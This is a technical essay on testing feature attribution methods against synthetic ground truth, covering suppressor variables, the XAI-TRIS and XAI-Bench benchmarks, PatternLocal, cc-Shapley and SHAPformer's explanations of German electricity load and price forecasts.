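| Interventional Shapley value | Average marginal contribution | 1 |
| Observational Shapley value | Average marginal contribution | 0.75 |
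| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest input change that brings the output to 0 | X₂ must fall by 1 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling X₂ | 2 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in mean squared error after removing X₂ | 1 |

Wilming and colleagues also found methods that give the suppressor an attribution of zero. One, called Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Another, FIRM, measures how much the average output varies with the feature's value. In the example, the output equals *Y*, which is independent of X₂, so both methods return zero for X₂.

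The last two rows of the table show why perturbation metrics, such as pixel flipping, favour explanations that credit suppressors. Changing only X₂ stops it from cancelling with X₁, so the error rises and the tester counts X₂ as important. The error rises only partly because the changed inputs are unrealistic. Some testers retrain the model without the feature, but the error still rises, because the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5 instead of 0. If the data also contained an input that the model ignored, the association property would require zero attribution for both that input and X₂, while a perturbation metric would favour an explanation that ranked X₂ higher.

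### When features matter only together

The association property judges each feature alone, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose that *Y* = X₁X₂ and that each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither input alone is related to *Y*, but together they determine it. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) use a similar product to argue that measuring one feature at a time isn't enough. Their printed version uses inputs of 0 and 1, and the argument fails for those values because learning that X₁ is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.

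One proposed Shapley value evaluates features jointly but still assigns zero to a pure suppressor. The main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise blood glucose, but the breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. Observational Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative attribution for diabetes because it accounts for a high glucose reading. Someone could misread this as a health benefit.

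cc-Shapley measures what breakfast adds to a known glucose value by treating the glucose as if someone had set it to that value in the patient's body. A value set from outside contains no information about its usual causes, so breakfast adds nothing. Breakfast does help interpret the actual glucose reading, but cc-Shapley counts that help towards glucose.

For the meter, this method gives 1.25 to the reading and 0 to the cabinet temperature. The reading contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, while the temperature contributes 0 either way. The attributions sum to 1.25 instead of 2, which leaves 37.5 MW of the forecast unexplained. The method also requires a causal graph, and it explains the target rather than a particular model.

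Observational values can mislead about associated features too. In another synthetic example from Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its observational values count against diabetes. Diabetes and body mass both affect the two blood-sugar measurements in the data, so a high body mass index partly accounts for high blood sugar. The association property doesn't rule out this reversal, because body mass index is associated with diabetes.

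### Experiments with planted suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes an early benchmark of 8 × 8 pixel images. Each image combines a signal that depends on the class, a distractor that doesn't, and correlated noise. The signal covers the upper left and lower left, and the distractor covers the upper left and upper right. The upper right contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The ground-truth mask contains only the signal's pixels.

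They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, accuracy was nearly perfect, but the areas under the ROC curve for LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Permutation importance gave lower scores to the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor, than to the upper right, where there is no signal.

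Pattern's success follows largely from the definitions. When a classifier is nearly perfect, a pixel's covariance with the output is almost the same as its covariance with the class, and the mask marks the pixels whose covariance with the class isn't zero. Two versions of Pattern for single images also scored well, but their explanations hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

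*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses harder problems, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in each dataset. Each image contains tetrominoes (shapes made of four blocks) on a noisy background. In the linear version, the class determines whether a T or an L appears, each at its own fixed position. A second version multiplies the shape and the background instead of adding them, and a third moves and rotates the shape at random. In the XOR version, both shapes appear, and the class depends on whether they are both brighter or both darker than the background, or one of each.

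Smoothing the background noise creates the suppressors, because neighbouring pixels then share noise and a network can use the pixels around a shape to estimate the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of classifier and found that explanations usually matched the ground-truth mask less well with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge filter that does not use the model beat nearly all the methods in the XOR and rotated versions.

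Suppressors may not be the only cause of the lower scores, because Clark and colleagues chose the signal's weight separately for each background to make the classifiers accurate enough. In the multiplicative version, the weight was 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. Only the XOR version used the same weight for both backgrounds.

The XOR mask also conflicts with the association property. Each shape is bright in half the images in each class, so none of its pixels is related to the class on its own. The mask still marks these pixels as important, which is sensible because their combination determines the class. Clark and colleagues allow for this by also accepting features that are linked to the target by construction.

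### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended Pattern to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does. It then takes training samples near the input and calculates the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output.

They illustrate it with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The weights of its linear approximation always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, which removes *d* from the output:

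$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3=w_1s_1+w_2s_2+(w_1-w_2+w_3)\,d=w_1s_1+w_2s_2$$

The output therefore has no covariance with x₃, and PatternLocal gives x₃ zero, whereas LIME gives it credit for its weight.

Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for neighbourhoods of any width, but their proof uses covariances from the whole dataset. Within a very narrow neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently. The covariances are then nearly proportional to the weights, so PatternLocal again attributes importance to x₃. PatternLocal can remove a suppressor only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to capture the correlations between inputs.

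On the XAI-TRIS data, PatternLocal matched the masks better than all the other methods in the XOR and rotated versions, except that edge filters did as well or better for rotated shapes on smoothed backgrounds. A cleaner test of suppressors used a smaller XOR dataset in which the signal's weight stayed at 0.2 while smoothed noise gradually replaced independent noise. The other methods got worse as the share of smoothed noise grew, while PatternLocal remained stable.

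A user would probably see a smaller advantage from PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods to match the masks of validation images, and nobody has such masks for real data. They tuned four settings for PatternLocal, one for LIME and none for several other methods.

They also used semi-synthetic data, real brain scans with artificial lesions, where the ranking depended on how much of each explanation they scored. Their main score was the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the credit would have to move to match the mask, so lower is better. For complete explanations, PatternLocal scored 0.166 and integrated gradients scored 0.101. When they kept only attributions above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, PatternLocal did better, scoring 0.102 compared with 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's credit fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for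 integrated gradients.

### Two arguments about the same model

The case against crediting X₂ has three premises:

1. People who read that a feature is important assume that it is related to the target.
2. They rely on this assumption when they check models, look for causes or decide what to change.
3. X₂ is unrelated to the target.

It follows that credit for X₂ misleads people, so a tester should count it as an error. The opposing case builds on the argument of Janzing and colleagues for interventional values:

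1. An explanation of a model should describe how its output depends on its inputs.
2. Raising X₂ by one while keeping X₁ fixed raises the output by one.

An attribution of zero for X₂ would therefore describe the model wrongly. The formulas show that X₂ is unrelated to the target and that the model's output depends on it. Both sides can accept these facts, but they disagree about what an explanation is for.

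The claim about what people assume is plausible, but Wilming and colleagues present it as a belief and don't test it on users. It also doesn't fit every purpose, and Haufe and colleagues grant that developers may want to know which inputs a model uses so they can delete the rest. A developer who deleted X₂ because its attribution was zero would make the forecasts worse, even after retraining.

Crediting a feature because the model uses it, as the opposing case does, can suggest the wrong remedy. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from another input. Suppose X₁ is a test score that understates the ability of one group, X₂ is group membership and *Y* is ability. The model's output, X₁ + X₂, is independent of group membership. If an auditor objected to the credit for X₂ and had X₂ removed, the new model would rely on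 X₁ alone, which has a correlation of −0.71 with group membership.

Suppressors are also easy to confuse with shortcuts, which predict the target in the training data but may not elsewhere. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of an image watermark, which could be either, and notes that attributions alone can't distinguish the two. The difference matters when conditions change. If someone repaired the fan, X₂ would always be 0 and X₁ would equal *Y*, so the forecasts would still be correct, whereas a model that relied on a shortcut could fail once the shortcut disappeared.

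Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only features that both influence the model and are associated with the target. This would keep only the reading in the meter example, and it would keep no pixels in the XOR problem if the tester checked each pixel's association with the target separately.

### The same explanation marked right and wrong

A synthetic test can't settle this dispute, because its builder has to take a side to define the ground truth. The next table scores three explanations of the meter forecast in units of 50 MW. The first two scores are mean absolute errors, so lower is better. The last is relevance mass accuracy against a mask that contains only X₁, so higher is better.

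| Explanation (X₁, X₂) | Error against interventional truth | Error against observational truth | Mass accuracy against association mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley (1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Observational Shapley (1.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.625 |
| cc-Shapley (1.25, 0) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |

Each explanation gets a perfect score under the definition it was built for.

A dataset's builder can also create suppressors accidentally. In Hertel and colleagues' load data, whether last Tuesday was a holiday doesn't affect next week's load, but it helps a model interpret a flat load curve on that day. An observational ground truth for each day's holiday flag would give last Tuesday's flag some credit, while an association mask would exclude it. Their test doesn't reveal this conflict because they treat the flags for both weeks as one feature, and next week's holidays do affect the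 load.

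## From synthetic tests to real-world models

Researchers test attribution methods on synthetic data to learn whether they can trust the same methods on real data. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with five premises:

1. The method recovered the true attributions on data from a certain generator.
2. Users of the real model want the kind of attribution that the test counted as true.
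3. The real data resemble the synthetic data in every property that affects the method's errors.
4. The real model went through comparable training.
5. The method would do equally well on data from other generators with those properties.

If all five conditions hold, the method's explanations of the real model should be about as accurate as they were in the test, but a good test score establishes only the first condition.

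### Testing the premises

Readers can check whether the test used the right definition without new data. The ground truth for the load generator is meant to be observational, which suits someone who wants to know which records help to forecast the load. An engineer who suspects a faulty thermometer wants to know how the forecast would change if only the temperature input changed. SHAPformer's good score isn't evidence about that question, which is interventional.

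Many differences between real and synthetic data are harmless. Expressing the load in megawatts instead of arbitrary units, for example, multiplies the attributions and their errors by the same factor. Correlation between inputs matters more because it can make interventional and observational values differ. In the earlier linear example, *f* = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), let ρ be the correlation between x₂ and x₃. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, and the observational ones are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. A method that computes interventional values perfectly therefore has a mean absolute error of ρ/3 when scored against the observational truth. It would get a perfect score on a test with independent inputs, but its error would be 0.27 at a correlation of 0.8. The load generator can't reveal this error for temperature, month and hour because it draws the temperature independently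 of the other two, but German weather data could.

Training matters because a score applies to the combination of a method and the network it explained. In Fontanesi and colleagues' graph experiments, integrated gradients looked perfect on one network and mediocre on another. SHAPformer's method and network are inseparable, so someone who already uses an ordinary Transformer can't use SHAPformer to explain it. They would get an explanation of a new network instead.

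The last premise, that one generator represents many, has the least support in most studies. Explaining more samples from the same generator gives a more precise estimate of the error on that generator but no information about the error on others. Even if testers drew generators at random from all the relevant ones, a method that fails on a tenth of them would pass 30 in a row 4% of the time, and a method that fails on half would pass a single test half the time. In practice, researchers write generators that are easy to analyse instead of drawing them at random.

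Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that no method had the best SIM on more than one of their three types of data, which is some evidence of how much the choice of data matters. They conclude that no method is likely to be best for every task, and that synthetic tests complement evaluations in real applications but don't replace them.

### Why a failure is more conclusive than a pass

A claim that a method is reliable covers every case of a given kind, so one counterexample refutes it, but passing a test shows only that the claim held in one case. Haufe and colleagues make this point in the April 2026 version of their paper. They write that benchmarks with a ground truth can "only provide partial validation", because no benchmark can cover every realistic setting, but can invalidate a method through counterexamples. They recommend adding theoretical analysis wherever possible.

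A bad score is a counterexample only after the tester has ruled out other causes, such as an error in the ground truth, a different definition of attribution or a model that hasn't learned the generator. Lee and colleagues ruled out an unlearned generator by pairing each tabular dataset with a hand-built network that computes the dataset's formula perfectly. Such tests don't have to be realistic to reveal real faults, and these artificial networks exposed a normalisation fault in Captum.

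When a method fails a synthetic test, narrower claims about it can still be true. LIME assigned importance to suppressor pixels in the image benchmarks, which refutes the claim that it highlights only features associated with the target. It may still work well on data without correlated noise, but anyone who relies on it needs some evidence that their own data lack such noise.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a method is reliable when unreliable methods rarely pass it. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being reliable, and reliable methods pass 90% of the time. If unreliable methods pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the method is reliable to 90%. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it to only 53%. Giving no credit to the two random covariates in the load data is weak evidence of reliability, because PermutationSHAP did so despite its large errors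 elsewhere.

### SHAPformer on German load and price data

For forecasts on the real TransnetBW load data, SHAPformer's explanations emphasise past load, while those of the ordinary Transformer emphasise the calendar. There are no true attributions to show which explanations are more accurate. Because SHAPformer's explanations came closer to the ground truth on synthetic data, Hertel and colleagues are confident that its real-world explanations are also more faithful to the relationships in the data.

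They also forecast hourly electricity prices for Germany and Luxembourg, with wind speed and solar irradiance as covariates. SHAPformer has a root mean squared error of €33.00 per megawatt-hour, compared with €35.79 for the ordinary Transformer. It again identifies the target's own past as the key input. More wind and sun lower the predicted price, as expected, because wind and solar power leave less demand for other plants to meet. This check confirms the direction of the effects but not their size, since an explanation that doubled the effect of wind would also pass.

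Hertel and colleagues are confident about the data, but this doesn't mean that the explanations of the ordinary Transformer are wrong. That network may depend mostly on the calendar. If so, an explanation that emphasises the calendar is true to the model, and SHAPformer's different ranking correctly describes a different model.

Besides SHAPformer's score in the synthetic test, there is a theoretical reason to expect its lead on observational attributions to persist on real data. Its training pushes its value function towards the observational one on any dataset, and the other SHAP methods have no such tendency. But the theory gives no reason to expect errors on real data to be as small as in the test.

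The errors could easily be larger because the real training data are so limited. The synthetic training set has 100,000 independent samples. The real load model learned from data for 2015 to 2018, which contain only about 104 non-overlapping two-week samples and four Christmases. SHAPformer has to learn a value for every coalition from these records. The price model learned from data for October 2020 to the end of 2023, so its training data included each calendar month only three or four times. Its attributions for the month show no clear pattern, and Hertel and colleagues suspect that they reflect high prices in particular periods. The one clear failure on synthetic data, underestimating the month, could also occur on real data, where the month is even more redundant because the temperature also reveals the season.

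Hertel and colleagues trained each network five times on the real data and measured how much the importance percentages varied. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points, averaged over the features:

| Method | Load | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 5.57 | 5.39 |
| SHAPformer | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| PermutationSHAP | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| WindowSHAP | 0.40 | 0.73 |

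SHAPformer's importance values vary at least twice as much as those of the other SHAP methods. This doesn't mean it is less accurate, because a stable method can be consistently wrong. An explanation that gave every feature the same importance would have an instability of zero, and WindowSHAP, the most stable method here, was much less accurate than SHAPformer on the synthetic data.

The variation does put a lower limit on SHAPformer's error. The observational importance of a feature depends only on the data if the model is perfect, so five runs with different values can't all be true to the data. If φ is the true value and φ with a hat is the value from a random training run, then

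$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi-\phi)^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi]-\phi\bigr)^2$$

The typical error of a single run therefore can't be smaller than the standard deviation, which is about 1.6 points for an average feature in the load data. Averaging five runs, as Hertel and colleagues do, reduces the random part to about 0.7 points but leaves any error that all the runs share. The gap between SHAPformer and the other methods over past load is probably too wide to result from retraining. Retraining could explain the order of the month, the temperature and the holidays, because SHAPformer gives these three similar importance.

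The published article is more cautious than the December 2025 preprint in some respects. In the preprint, Hertel and colleagues wrote that the match with the ground truth "confirms" that SHAPformer captures the true dependencies; in the article, they changed this to "suggests". They also added the instability and the small number of datasets to the limitations. The sentence about their confidence in the real-world explanations is nearly identical in both versions. That confidence is reasonable as a comparison between methods under the observational definition. The added limitations cast more doubt on their broader expectation that SHAPformer will generalise well to other uses, which rests on one synthetic dataset and two real ones from the same industry.

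Real records don't include true attributions, but a researcher could still use them to check the coalition values behind SHAPformer's attributions. With past load counted as one feature, the load data have seven features and 128 coalitions. Training a separate ordinary Transformer on each coalition would give an estimate of its observational value, much as Frye and colleagues did with random forests. An ordinary Transformer takes 0.26 hours to train, so training all 128 would take about 33 hours. If Shapley values from these networks also ranked past load first, the ranking would probably be a property of the data under the observational rule rather than a quirk of SHAPformer. The check depends on the separate networks learning well from four years of data, and it wouldn't show which inputs the ordinary Transformer uses when it has all of them.

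### Varying the generator's settings

Testers can also broaden the synthetic evidence by varying the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library for this purpose. It draws features from normal distributions, mixtures of normal distributions or multinomial distributions, then computes the target from the features. Users can change settings such as the correlation between features and see how each method's score changes.

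The library scores an explanation by the Pearson correlation between its attributions and the trained model's observational Shapley values, which the library can calculate because the data distribution is known. These values come from the trained model itself, so a model that hasn't learned the generator doesn't distort the score. Correlation ignores scale, so an explanation with every attribution twice as large as it should be would still score 1. For a forecast in megawatts, the mean absolute error would be more informative.

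For the load generator, a tester could vary the link between temperature and month, the persistence of the noise, the size of the month's effect and the number of training samples. The tester could then measure the same properties in the TransnetBW records and look up the error at those settings. Reducing the training set to about four years of data would be an easy start. Repeating the training with that amount of data would show whether SHAPformer's instability resembles the 1.6 points on real data.

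Testing every combination of six settings with three values each would require 729 networks. At 10.55 hours to train each SHAPformer, this would take 320 days on one machine. Changing one setting at a time requires only 13 networks and less than six days, but it misses errors that appear only when two properties occur together, such as persistent noise and a small training set. Either way, the tester assumes that the list of settings covers every property that matters. For example, no setting of the current load generator produces delayed effects.

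### Fitting a generator to real data

Instead of guessing realistic settings, a researcher can derive the generator from real records. Liu and colleagues include examples of real datasets converted to similar synthetic ones. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, describe a more elaborate procedure, developed at Mälardalen University in Sweden and Drexel University in the United States. They started from 7.6 million records of European flights in 2019, with 42 features and the take-off delay as the target. Their procedure has four steps:

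1. Group similar flights into six clusters with clearly different average delays.
2. Pick 300 real flights at random from each cluster.
3. Make 100 altered copies of each flight by adding random changes that average zero to the continuous features. Leave categories, such as the airport, unchanged.
4. Give each copy a random delay within its cluster's range.

The result is 180,000 synthetic flights that a company could share without revealing its records. To check realism, Islam and colleagues compared the distribution of each continuous feature with the original, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The average was about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the converted data of Liu and colleagues. Some similarity is inevitable, since every synthetic flight is a slightly altered real one. The measure also compares only one feature at a time, so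 it doesn't test whether the synthetic data preserves the correlations between features or their relationship to the delay.

That relationship is the weak point. Within a cluster, the delay is random, so features help to predict it only by indicating the cluster. This still implies observational Shapley values, because some feature values make a long-delay cluster more likely, but Islam and colleagues don't calculate them. They take their reference attributions from a second model, AddCBR. It predicts a flight's delay as the average of the three most similar flights and divides the prediction *ŷ* among the features:

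$$\phi_j=\hat y\,\frac{x_jw_j}{\sum_k x_kw_k}$$

Here *x* is a feature's value and *w* is its global importance in XGBoost, the decision-tree model being explained. The formula makes the attributions depend on the units. Suppose the prediction is 20 minutes, one feature is 30 minutes with a weight of 0.2, and another is 10 minutes with a weight of 0.4. The products *xw* are 6 and 4, so the attributions are 12 and 8 minutes. If the dataset records the first feature as 0.5 hours, its weight stays the same, because decision trees use only the order of a feature's values. But the products become 0.1 and 4, and the same prediction splits into about 0.5 and 19.5 minutes.

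Against this reference, SHAP's rankings scored 0.852 on average and LIME's 0.844, where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that SHAP agrees slightly better with AddCBR, not that it is closer to the truth. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single aviation dataset and that AddCBR isn't defined for neural networks.

A better fit would help only to a limited extent. If two inputs are always equal, the records can't show which one the generator should use, so the interventional attributions remain unknown. This doesn't affect observational attributions, but anyone who knew the real distribution well enough to fit it perfectly could calculate them directly, without testing a method first. Fitted generators are useful mainly for testing methods on realistic correlations and irregular distributions.

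### Planting a signal in real data

Semi-synthetic data avoid much of the fitting by keeping the real records and adding something known. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment did this by simulating the target. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations*, from March 2026, plants signals in the series themselves. It covers forecasts for thousands of related series, such as the sales of each product in each region and their totals. The largest of its four datasets has 20,022 sales series from the Dow chemical company, and another, M5, has 3,914 from Walmart.

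The benchmark creates random series that contain a known anomaly, such as one cycle of a sine wave or a stretch with unusually low variance. It assigns anomalies to particular series or external variables and adds them to the real data. It then scores the change in the explanation that results from this addition, so that the unknown correct explanation of the original data should cancel out.

One of the scores is how often a method identifies the right external variable. For sine-wave anomalies, averaged over four forecasting models, the results were:

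| Method | Dow | M5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.77 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. It was the best of the four methods on M5 and the worst on Dow, although both datasets had the same type of planted anomaly. The absolute scores aren't comparable across the two datasets, because guessing is easier with fewer external variables, but that doesn't explain the reversed order. Anyone who chose a method by testing on only one of these datasets would have been misled about the other.

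The benchmark assumes that the forecasting models use the planted anomalies. If a model ignores an anomaly, a correct explanation assigns it no importance and so gets a low score. Comparing the forecasts with and without the anomaly would reveal many such cases.

Subtraction also works cleanly only if the anomaly doesn't interact with other inputs. Suppose a model multiplies past sales by a holiday factor, and the reference point is sales of 100 and a factor of 1. For sales of 120 and a factor of 1.5, the forecast is 180, and the Shapley values are 25 for past sales and 55 for the holiday. Adding an anomaly of 40 units to past sales changes these values to 75 and 65. The holiday's attribution rises by 10 although the holiday factor is unchanged, and a score that treats any change outside the planted location as an error would penalize this correct result. If the researchers train separate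 models before and after adding the anomaly, differences between training runs also affect the score.

Planting a signal in the TransnetBW data could provide a cleaner test. A researcher could choose 10% of days at random, subtract 500 MW from the load on those days, and give the models a flag that marks such days in the coming week. The flag is independent of every other input, so the interventional and observational rules agree. For a model that has learned the effect, the flag's true attribution is −450 MW on a marked day and +50 MW on any other day. The test would show whether SHAPformer and the methods that explain the ordinary Transformer correctly estimate the size of a holiday-like effect amid real weather and noise, but it wouldn't test how they divide credit between past load and the calendar.

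Testing that division requires a simulated target. The researcher could keep the real calendar and weather and generate two versions of the load. In the first, the load would follow the calendar closely. In the second, its level would also drift from week to week, so past load would contain information that no other input has and its true importance would be higher. A trustworthy method should assign past load more importance in the second version. If SHAPformer assigned it the same high importance in both, its ranking for the real load would be weak evidence about what the load depends on.
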